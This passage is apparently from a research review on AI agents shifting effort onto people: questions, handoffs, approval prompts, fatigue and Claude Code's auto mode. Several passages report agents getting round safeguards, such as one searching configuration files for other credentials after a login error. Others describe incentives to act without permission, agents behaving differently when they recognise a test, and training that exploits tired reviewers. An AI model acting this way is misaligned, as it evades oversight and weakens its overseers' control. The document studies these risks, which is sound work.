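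The table shows this for w = κ = η = 1, c = 0.1 and a = 0.5. There is an even chance that the records contain the answer, and one search is enough to find out. In the "ask first" column, the agent also searches if the person is unavailable.

| Other work left | Expected cost if it searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The extra work makes asking first the better choice, and the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. The difference in cost is small and depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If the agent had to stop searching once it had asked, searching first would be better in both cases. A tool that lets agents withdraw questions can therefore lower the total cost while giving people more questions to answer.

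### Several agents and one person

When several agents share one person, answering one agent delays answers to the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* illustrates this with three tasks. In this example, the person is always available but can answer only one question per period, and one quick search shows whether the records contain the answer.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records hold the answer |
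|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one, while B's agent searches. The expected total cost is then 6.10, against 6.14 for answering B first. If C is also waiting, the person should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C. The expected total cost is then 7.36, against 7.65 for answering A first. Adding C doesn't change A or B, so a score based on each task alone can't always pick the right question.

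Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. The paper's Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates it by solving small problems. It calculates Vᵢ, the lowest expected cost of task i with a person of its own, and Vᵢⱼ, the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The extra cost of sharing is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

The policy estimates the future cost of the tasks by adding up every Vᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. For example, suppose two agents can do nothing until the person answers, delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The less urgent task waits an average of two extra periods, so Δ is 2.

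On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. The table shows how much the policy reduced this cost compared with simpler rules.

| Rule | Average saving from the pairwise policy |
|---|---|
| Always ask, most urgent task first | 18.2% |
| Always ask, in random order | 30.6% |
| Finish other work, search once, then ask | 28.7% |
| Weigh each task's costs separately | 1.1% |

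An agent penalized only for its own searches would behave like the rules that always ask. Asking about the most urgent task first had a cost 31% higher than the best plan on average, and 60% higher when the person was available only a quarter of the time. Most of the improvement came from weighing each task's costs properly, without coordinating tasks. In a separate simulation, the advantage of coordinating tasks over weighing them separately grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

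A case study used real language models for the agents' work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated delivery deadline, searching through documents that included outdated and irrelevant requirements. The agents made no mistakes, so any difference in cost came from when they asked questions and which ones they asked.

Coordination helped most when the person was available a quarter of the time and each search cost 1.5. Agents that weighed their tasks separately never searched, because a first search was worth only 1.08, as calculated above. But if a second agent's question is also waiting, a successful search spares that agent an average of four periods of delay. This raises the value of success from 4.5 to 8.5 and the expected value of the search to 2.04, which exceeds its cost. The pairwise policy made 3.6 searches per set of four tasks and cut questions from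 4.0 to 3.0. It saved 11.2% on average, though results varied widely across the ten sets. Coordination saved nothing when the person was always available and the search cost was high.

The "person" in the case study was a script that returned the correct requirement whenever the simulation made it available. The simulation did not include people misunderstanding questions, changing their minds or losing track of other work. The savings therefore depend on assumed prices for interruptions and answers. The model also limits people to one answer per period, while a real manager might answer five questions in one sitting.

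Agents in the model never act on a guess either. A real agent can act on its best guess and redo the work if the guess is wrong, which may take less effort than asking when mistakes are easy to reverse. The policy also requires estimates of p, α and a. In the tests with wrong estimates, the average cost stayed within 0.74% of the best possible, but the cost was 10.3% above the best possible in the worst case, where the estimate of how often the person was available was too low.

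### Asking people for judgement

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with real people. The agent broke a task into steps and called on the user when a step needed their abilities, information or authority. Each participant had filled in a questionnaire beforehand, which gave the agent a record of what they could contribute. In the comparison system, the user led the work and called on the AI for help. Both systems used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

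Sixteen people planned trips and another sixteen wrote story outlines. Each person used both systems, for 15 minutes each.

| Measure | User leads | Agent calls on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Stories: share of comparisons won with human judges | 37% | 61% |
| Stories: self-rated mental effort | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but not by a statistically significant amount. Participants said that when they led the work, they had to write prompts repeatedly and check the results. When the agent led, it mostly asked about preferences and choices, and requested few low-value confirmations. An agent can therefore ask people for input and still reduce their total effort, if it takes over enough of the planning and coordination.

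The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the requests themselves, because the agent also guided users step by step, which might have helped even if it had asked for less. Every session had the same time limit, so the results don't show whether people saved time. Tang and colleagues also did not compare computing costs. Some participants felt "carried along" by the agent. Tang and colleagues suggest adding brief checkpoints to give users more control, but users would then have to put in some of the effort the agent had saved them.

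## How can cost shifting be told apart from appropriate deferral?

Counting an agent's requests can't distinguish cost shifting from appropriate deferral. Suppose two shopping agents each ask a customer one question. The first asks the customer to confirm which order they mean, which wastes the customer's time because the account holds only one order. The second asks whether the customer would accept a particular replacement, which is worth asking because only the customer can decide.

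Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, use a similar pair to introduce a measure called user-attention cost. It charges for each question and adds surcharges for questions that are hard to read or not worth asking. For a whole session, the cost is

A = Σ [1 + κₑ(1 − r/20) + κᵥ(1 − v/10)],

where the sum runs over the agent's questions. A language model acting as a judge gives each question a readability score r, from 0 to 20, and a value score v, from 0 to 10. The weights κₑ and κᵥ set the size of the surcharges. Both are 1 in the study, so a question costs between 1 and 3 units.

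For readability, the judge considers whether the message is short, makes one clear request and avoids jargon. For value, the judge sees the conversation up to the question but not the reply or the outcome. A question gets a high value score only if it meets four criteria:

- The answer isn't already in the conversation.
- The agent can't find the answer with its tools.
- The task requires the answer.
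- The user can supply it.

In a made-up example, both questions score 18 for readability, but the needless confirmation has a value of 2 and the question that replaces it has a value of 9. The confirmation costs 1.9 units and its replacement costs 1.2.

Two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to check the measure against human opinion. In 60 of the pairs, both conversations contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring in 75% of cases. The value score alone matched their judgments in 73.6% of cases, while the number of words in the questions matched in 56.7%, little better than guessing. People seem to mind pointless questions more than long ones. However, the annotators were reading transcripts and didn't have to answer the questions themselves.

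The measure also leaves out the work of carrying out a request. A clear and necessary instruction to drive to the office and press a reset button scores about one unit, the same as a clear and necessary question with a one-word answer. The measure also treats a question as unnecessary whenever the agent could find the answer itself, even if asking would take less total effort, as with the caterer's name in the previous section. User-attention cost is therefore better at detecting avoidable requests than at detecting cost shifting.

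### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues used the measure to study interruption budgets, which limit how many optional questions an agent may ask during a task. They tested eight models on customer service and online shopping, with simulated customers who revealed their preferences only when asked. Requests that company rules require, such as identity checks, did not count towards the limit.

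| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Task reward kept | Benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents can do much of the work without asking questions. They earned 49.4 points out of 100 with unlimited questions, and would have earned roughly 35 with none. Limiting them to one question therefore removes a small share of the total reward but half of the gain from asking.

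Some of the removed questions had little value. Those beyond the third yielded 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. But an agent can't tell from a cap alone which questions to drop. When the agent also checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, it dropped 20% of the low-value questions and only 5% of the high-value ones. Without that record, the check removed low-value and high-value questions alike.

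The number of questions an agent asked showed how demanding it was, but was a poor guide to how useful the questions were. On phone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked an average of 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9.

### Questions the agent should have asked

An agent can also score well on question value by asking one excellent question and guessing everything else. In the shopping tasks, customers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents with no cap on their questions discovered only 31.1% of them. When an agent asks too few questions, the user has more work to do later, such as returning the wrong product or fixing a program that does the wrong thing.

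The coding and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* penalize both kinds of mistake. Annotators removed or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, creating gaps that the agent can't fill by searching or guessing. The agent can put questions to a simulated colleague, who supplies a missing fact only if a question targets it. The benchmark then calculates

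- precision P, the share of questions that target a real gap;
- recall R, the share of gaps that the agent asks about; and
- Ask-F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

Ask-F1 averages precision and recall in a way that keeps the score low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to find four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question, and finds one of the five gaps with it, scores 33%.

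| Model | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 56% | 18% | 28% |

GPT-5.3 Codex mostly asked too little, while GLM-5.1 asked many questions that didn't address the gaps in the task. Newer models complete far more of the tasks. On the current ranking for *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 solves 79.7% within three attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 solves 77.3% and Grok 4.7 solves 76.0%, compared with 39.7% for GPT-5.5 and 4.3% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Almost no task can be completed while a gap remains, so the leading models must be finding most of the gaps. Their success rates don't measure how many needless questions they ask.

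Training can improve both the precision and the recall of an agent's questions. In one experiment, the model Qwen3 32B earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It also earned a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had asked about. Precision and recall both rose on new tasks, and training on database tasks improved questions on coding tasks and vice versa. However, the penalty for useless questions was small. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 and adds 0.25 to the final reward, for a total of 0.55, so the agent still gains overall if it asks five useless questions for each useful one.

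HiL-Bench gives an agent no opportunity to hand over manual work, because the simulated colleague won't run a test or fetch a file and answers any such request with "irrelevant question". A high Ask-F1 is good evidence that an agent recognizes when it lacks information, but weaker evidence about how it would behave with a helpful user who does whatever it asks.

Both measures also rely on a language model to decide which questions matter. For some tasks, this can be calculated instead. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, in which an optimization program determines whether a hidden fact would change the best plan. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similarly worded facts that didn't. Their questions were only slightly better at targeting the facts that mattered than questions chosen without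 regard to the plan.

### Why a likely failure doesn't justify a handoff

An agent's request for help is justified only if the person's involvement improves the expected outcome by more than their time is worth. A high chance that the agent would fail alone is not enough. Suppose a finished task is worth $5, an agent has a 20% chance of success alone, and a handoff takes $2 of a person's time. If the person raises the chance of success to 90%, the expected gain is $3.50, and the handoff is worthwhile. If the task depends on a file that someone deleted last year, the person may raise the chance only to 25%. The expected gain is then 25 cents, so the handoff is not worthwhile, even though the agent was equally likely to fail alone in both cases.

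Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, call the quantity that matters the intervention advantage:

τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h).

Here h is the situation so far, and each Q is the expected value of the final result after an action, minus the action's costs. An estimate of the agent's risk of failure describes only Q_continue, not whether help would work. When giving up is also an option, the right choice is whichever of continuing, getting help, or giving up has the highest Q.

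Researchers compared the value of letting an agent continue, handing its task to an expert, and stopping in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They replayed an agent's run up to a decision, then tried each option from that point. When the estimated risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and stopping in 48%. More accurate risk estimates didn't help tell these two groups apart, because their risks were similar.

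The researchers also trained a controller on the results of the different options and tested it on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handoff. This controller handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. A controller that responded to the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. When every task was handed over, 40% succeeded.

The helper in these tests was a stronger model, and each handoff had a small fixed cost. People are slower and their costs vary more, so the percentages may not carry over. The replay method is still useful for auditing requests to people. An auditor could return to the moment before an agent asked a programmer to run the tests, give one copy of the agent the programmer's help, make another copy do the step itself, and compare the outcomes after subtracting the joint cost of each. This comparison would measure cost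 shifting as it is defined. It requires restarting the session exactly, which is easy with a copied code repository but hard with a phone call to a customer.

### Changing one thing at a time

A replay can show that a request was wasteful, but not why the agent made it. To investigate why, a researcher can change one feature of the situation and see whether the agent still asks. Four changes are useful: telling the agent to do the step itself, changing how much work the step takes the agent, changing how much work the request makes for the person, and removing the person.

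Suppose an agent repairing a program asks a programmer to fetch a log from a server. Fetching the log would cost the agent $0.40, and asking costs it $0.02. The programmer needs three minutes, worth $2, and is no more reliable at the job than the agent. The agent may have asked because it learned to avoid its own costs regardless of anyone else's, because it doesn't know it can reach the server, or because it has no access. The table shows what each explanation predicts, alongside an agent that minimizes the joint cost.

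| Situation | Avoids only its own costs | Minimizes joint cost | Has access but doesn't realize it | Has no access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Asks | Fetches the log | Asks | Asks |
| Fetching is free for the agent | Fetches the log | Fetches the log | Asks | Asks |
| Fetching costs the agent $3 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| The programmer needs only ten seconds, worth $0.11 | Asks | Asks | Asks | Asks |
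| The programmer replies "you do it" | Fetches the log | No request to refuse | Tries and succeeds | Fails or explains what it lacks |
| No person is available | Fetches the log | Fetches the log | Gives up, or tries and succeeds | Reports that it can't continue |

*You Do It*, from the collection of working habits described earlier, recommends answering an agent's request with "you do it", even when the user doubts that the agent can manage. The agent's next attempt shows whether the request was avoidable. It doesn't show whether the agent was saving its own resources or didn't know what it could do, since it would succeed when pushed in either case.

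An agent may ask a person to do a step because it avoids only its own costs, or because it doesn't know it has the access to do the step itself. Making the step free for the agent helps distinguish these cases, since the first agent no longer has a reason to ask and the second still does. Raising the agent's cost is less informative, because an agent that minimizes the combined cost to itself and the person will also ask more often once its own cost is high enough.

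Changing the person's cost shows whether the agent takes it into account. If a request takes the programmer three minutes instead of ten seconds, an agent that minimizes the joint cost stops asking, but one that considers only its own costs keeps asking. The clearest sign of learned cost shifting is therefore that the agent stops asking when its own cost is removed, but keeps asking when the person's cost rises.

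Real agents will rarely switch so cleanly. Researchers could instead measure how the share of runs with a request changes as the agent's cost and the person's cost vary. If adding $1 to the agent's own cost changes that share as much as taking $10 off the person's cost, the agent is giving the person's time a tenth of its proper weight.

Each change must leave the stakes and the agent's uncertainty unchanged. Slowing the server would make the log harder for the agent to fetch, but it would also delay the user, so it is better to change the price of fetching the log. Telling the agent that the programmer is in a meeting makes interrupting more disruptive, but it also makes a quick reply less likely. Stating how long the step will take the programmer avoids this problem.

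The tests also need many runs. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found that the same agent's token and compute use varies widely between attempts. Reliably detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of runs with requests would take about 350 runs in each condition.

### Do models respond to costs sensibly?

These predictions assume that an agent responds to the incentives it sees. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The study tested seven open-weight models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer each question alone or pass it to an expert of stated accuracy. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost points for consulting the expert.

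At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, consulting the expert was always a mistake, because even a correct answer from the expert left the model with −0.5 points, while a wrong answer of its own would have earned 0. The models still consulted the expert between 20.8% and 94.1% of the time. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 points should have reduced requests by about 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, but in four of the models requests rose by 12 to 14 percentage points.

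In five models, adding a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds raised requests by 0.7 to 23 points, although the statement did not affect the score. The models nearly always identified the larger of two numbers, but when they had to combine accuracies and costs, they chose the better action only 58.5–69.0% of the time. Giving them the expected score of each option raised this to 83.4–99.7%.

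You and colleagues also moved the cost from consulting the expert to answering alone, which resembles a penalty on an agent's own work. In six of the seven models, requests to the expert changed by less than the scores implied. In another task, answering alone used up a battery. Raising that cost from 0.1 to 1.5 points increased requests by 2.4 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 1.0 in Gemma-4-E4B-it.

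Mentioning a computing charge may by itself cause an agent to make more requests, which a researcher could easily mistake for the agent protecting its own budget. The comparison condition should therefore use the same sentence with a charge of zero, and the researcher should try several wordings. Telling the agent the total cost of each option would help distinguish indifference to people's time from poor arithmetic.

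The opposite result would be just as easy to misread. A cost penalty in training usually doesn't appear in the agent's instructions, so the agent may have learned a fixed habit of asking that doesn't change when a researcher later states a penalty. Models whose instructions contain an effort level tied to the penalty, such as the DeepSeek model described earlier, are better test subjects because training has already linked that number to an actual penalty. Even in these models, a low effort level may also make the agent less capable, which changes the value of asking.

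Training makes models more sensitive to stated costs. After fine-tuning on the expert task, they lost 59–87% fewer points to bad decisions on new questions of the same kind. Most of the models in these experiments were small, and those in the Qwen family had no more than 32 billion parameters. In a wider test of 46 models, including several recent ones from OpenAI, 16 still consulted the expert more than half the time at the highest cost.

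### Other ways to misread the tests

An agent that lacks permission for a step can look as if it is avoiding work. It may have a tool for reading server logs but no right to use it on this server, so before the test the researcher should confirm that the step works with the agent's own account. If the agent succeeds after being told "you do it", the researcher should also check the record of tool calls, which is better evidence than the answer that the agent did the step. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents often produced correct outputs for tasks whose essential tools had been removed. In 91 of 100 such cases checked by hand, the agent had answered without using any of the required tools, possibly from memory. The test should be run in an isolated copy of the system, because an agent under pressure may work around a restriction.

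An agent that misjudges its own abilities can seek help too rarely or too often. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model they tested overestimated its chance of success, and that several became more overconfident as they worked through a long task. This should lead them to ask for help too rarely. However, *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) describes agents that look up facts they already know because they misjudge what they can do unaided. Confidence that is accurate on average isn't enough for an agent to know when to ask for help. According to Princeton University, recent models' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than before, but their ability to tell which tasks they will solve has not improved consistently.

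A simple control is to tell the agent, before it starts, what its tools can reach. If the requests stop, the agent probably lacked that information. If they stop only when the step no longer costs the agent anything, it was more likely avoiding that cost.

Rules can also require an agent to ask. If a shop instructs its agent to confirm every cancellation, the agent should do so even when confirming is a greater burden on the customer. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues used a language model to separate required requests from optional ones. Its labels matched human labels 91% of the time, about as often as two people's labels matched each other. The remaining errors matter most when required requests are common, because a few mislabelled confirmations can make a careful agent look demanding. Running the same task with and without the rule would show how many requests the rule causes.

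AI judges also make mistakes about value. The judge in *Ask Less, Ask Better* agreed with people on 90% of comparisons between two questions, but a judge from another company agreed on only 76.9%. A judge that reads only the transcript may lack information about what the agent's tools can reach, which determines whether a request was avoidable. In HiL-Bench, the model that plays the colleague wrongly rejects about 9% of valid questions, so a good question can count as needless.

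Simulated users can make asking questions look more productive than it is with real users. When an agent in Zhou's study presented a faulty plan, real people left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. In a real session, an agent may need a second or third question to get the same information. An observer who expected one question to be enough would mistake the follow-ups for carelessness.

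An agent may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. If a scenario states a price for each minute of the user's time, the agent may show more consideration than it does in ordinary use. Researchers can make tests harder to recognize by changing one detail in real sessions. They can also check the results against product records, for example to see whether avoidable requests became more common after a developer increased its penalty on computing. Developers often make such a change when they release a new model, so the records alone can't show which of the two caused any increase.

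### Effects and motives

Cost shifting is defined only by its effects, so an auditor who can replay a session can identify it without taking a view on the agent's motives. The tests that change one cost at a time also show which costs affect the agent's behaviour. If its requests vary with its own costs but not with the person's, training probably produced that pattern.

Asking the agent for its reasons adds little, because it may offer a plausible explanation that had no part in the decision. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that a model can contain information about its own errors that its self-assessment doesn't use. In one experiment it discusses, a program that read a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.74 for asking the model itself. This evidence is about errors rather than motives, but it is a reason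 to expect gaps in what a model can report about itself.

Evidence from a model's internal states could eventually do better than self-reports. You et al. copied internal states from a run with one stated cost into a run of the same question with another, and checked whether the model's leaning towards asking moved as it would have if the stated cost had changed. It did so in both directions in 18 of 36 comparisons. This shows that a stated cost influences the model's leaning through specific internal states, but not that the model intends to spare itself at someone else's expense.

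For most practical purposes, the cause matters more than the motive because it determines the remedy. An agent that doesn't know it can reach the server needs a better description of its tools. One that lacks access needs permission, if its owner is willing to grant it. The way training penalizes resource use needs to change only when an agent asks for help in order to save its own resources.

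## What is different about asking for approval?

When an agent asks for approval, it hands the user a decision as well as some work, and the user becomes answerable for the result. This happens when an agent asks a programmer for permission to spend the programmer's money, for example, whereas asking the programmer to run a test hands over only work.

In the coding session described earlier, the agent could have signed up for the $15-a-month testing service by itself if the browser had stored a card number, but the purchase would still have been the programmer's decision. The need for authorization changes the test for cost shifting, which compares a handoff with the agent doing the step itself. If nobody has authorized the step and the agent doesn't ask, it must either do without the step or find a way within the permission it already has. An approval prompt is avoidable only if the user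 has already given an answer that covers the action.

### Money, time and blame

Suppose the programmer works for the web shop and pays with a company card. The programmer spends four minutes of work time, worth $4 at $60 an hour, reading about the testing service and then approves it. Six weeks later, the service leaks customers' addresses that it had copied from test orders, and the company's records show that the programmer approved the service.

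The company pays the $15 whether or not the agent asks, unless the programmer refuses. The programmer spends the four minutes only because the agent asks. Somebody has to answer for the leak either way, but the prompt moves the blame to the programmer. If the agent had signed up without asking, the company might have blamed the agent's developer or whoever gave the agent the card.

The joint cost already includes the money and the four minutes, and the leak lowers the value of the finished task, so adding the blame as a further cost would count the same harm twice. But the total doesn't show who bears the harm. If the agent's developer would otherwise have paid for the leak, the approval prompt makes the programmer worse off by an amount that the total doesn't show. Kapp, an economist who studied social costs, objected to such transfers even when they didn't raise the total.

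Asking for approval is easier to defend when the approver can judge the request. A programmer who spends four minutes on a company's home page may not learn what its service copies, while the agent may have read the full documentation. If the agent then asks only "Subscribe for $15 a month?", it gives the programmer the responsibility without the information. Adding "This service stores a copy of every test order" takes a few more seconds to read and helps the programmer make an informed decision.

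### The dilemma of charging for approvals

If training penalizes an agent for acting without permission but not for asking, the agent's safest habit is to ask about everything. The user then gets so many requests that they stop reading them.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates an approval system with 125 coding actions, most of them hard to classify. An automated guard gives each action a risk score and either lets it through or sends it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed a certain number. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20%.

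| Reviews before the person tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Past a certain point, more requests for approval make the system less safe. Turan acknowledges that this follows from assuming that people tire; the simulation did not measure anyone's fatigue. The high failure rates also reflect a weak guard and a deliberately difficult set of actions.

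The obvious remedy is to subtract something from the agent's reward for each prompt, but that makes it more attractive to act without permission. Let B be the reward for completing a step, r the chance that the user refuses and q the charge for asking. An agent that asks earns (1 − r)B − q on average, assuming a refusal earns nothing. An agent that goes ahead earns B − dF, where d is the chance that training detects the missing permission and F is the penalty if it does. Asking pays only if

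dF > rB + q.

Suppose the step is worth $5, the user refuses 3% of such requests, and the charge is $0.17, the price of ten seconds at $60 an hour. The right-hand side is then $0.32. If training detects one unauthorized action in twenty, the penalty must exceed $6.40 to make asking worthwhile, or $3 without the charge. For an action that the user would refuse half the time, the penalty must exceed $53.40, or $50 without the charge. The incentive to skip the prompt is therefore strongest for the actions that most need one, and it remains even if prompts are free.

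One solution is to block the action in software until the user agrees, so that acting without permission achieves nothing. The agent may then look for a way around the block. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's internal log in which an agent hit a login error and searched configuration files for other credentials instead of asking. Anthropic attributes such cases to overeagerness and doesn't mention a penalty for prompts. Another option is to exempt required approvals from the penalty, as the interruption budgets in the previous section did. Someone other than the agent then has to decide which approvals are required, since an agent that could label its own prompts as required could always avoid the penalty.

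### How well do people review prompts?

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default on most individual and team plans to auto mode, in which a separate model checks potentially harmful actions and blocks the dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains the change by noting that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work.

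The 97% figure doesn't by itself show carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The comparison with plans suggests that people engage more when asked about the direction of the work. That comparison is imperfect because a user may reject a plan just to change a detail, but refusing a command usually means that something is wrong with it.

An experiment provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

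The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate didn't change with the length of the session.

People also added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

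These results probably understate how carefully people protect their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a study environment could do real damage. Fatigue may not be the only reason for the decline over a session, since testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic was also announcing its own product, so it had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode beats manual review. Still, people could be four times as careful with their own projects and catch fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

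Turan's simulation assumes that a rested person catches everything. If a rested person catches only 17%, as in the early-session figure, most of the failure is present before fatigue sets in.

Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

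The automated check also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. In others, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions later. Automation removes the problem of fatigue, but it is still difficult to determine how much a person has authorized. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

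### What a prompt is worth

The value of an approval prompt depends on how often the person reviewing it catches a harmful action. Suppose one prompt in a hundred conceals an action that would do $200 of damage, and each prompt takes ten seconds of attention, worth $0.17. A reviewer who caught every harmful action would save an average of $2 per prompt. At the 17% rate from early in the testers' sessions, the average saving is $0.34, which still justifies the interruption. At 5%, it is $0.10, which doesn't. The same request can therefore be appropriate early in the day and waste the user's time a few hours later, even though the agent's reason for asking hasn't changed.

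The user's responsibility doesn't shrink in the same way. The record of the two-hundredth approval is the same whether the user studied the prompt or didn't read it.

Many users respond to frequent approval requests by giving permission in bulk, which hands over more authority than approving any single request would. By June 2026, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allow almost anything in practice, because an agent that can run any Python program can do whatever a Python program can do. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off.

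### Does agent design wear down its overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem is how developers build agents, and that telling users to pay more attention won't solve it. A user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging whether each step is safe and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Developers then ask the user to "review" and "double-check" but provide few tools for doing so.

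Mitchell and colleagues also argue that, over time, "oversight degrades the overseer". They apply to agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when a rare emergency requires them to step in. People who delegate coding to agents, they argue, gradually lose touch with the code and with the skills they would need to spot a bad change.

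A feedback loop could make this worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a reward. That training would favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would produce more quick approvals, even if no developer intended it. This resembles cost shifting, except that the agent gains from the user's inattention instead of their labour.

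The evidence for the first part is good, and Anthropic's experiment adds to it. The long-term claims are less certain. Mitchell and colleagues draw on studies of automation, developers' own accounts and early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. None of this work follows the same people over months to see whether they get worse at supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and don't measure it.

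The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It responds that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize as a plan unfolds. But people have already adapted in one sense, by turning off the approval prompts.

A more constructive reply is that fewer, better-placed approvals can preserve control. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. Their remedies include written limits on what an agent may do without asking, automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, and batch review, in which the agent presents all its changes together after finishing a unit of work. They would keep an explicit confirmation before consequential steps. They doubt that better interfaces are enough, so they also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors to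 test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment failed what was in effect a planted-error test.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a similar trend in industry. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both called approval fatigue a central weakness, and several sources recommended matching the kind of oversight to the length and stakes of the task. Amazon's tool for building agents, for example, can either ask for a simple confirmation or return control to the person, who can change the details or add information before the agent acts.

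Reducing the number of prompts probably won't help much on its own, because testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. What people are asked to approve seems to matter more. The high rejection rate for plans is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people catch dangerous plans. A direct test would be to hide the same dangerous step in a plan for some testers and in a single command for others, then compare how often each group refuses it.

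Fewer prompts also bring back Bainbridge's irony. After auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval if it can't make progress. A user who has been away for hours must then judge an unusual case with little context. The testers in Anthropic's study saw prompts throughout their sessions, so we can't predict from their results how well people would do after hours away.

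### Spending limits and advance mandates

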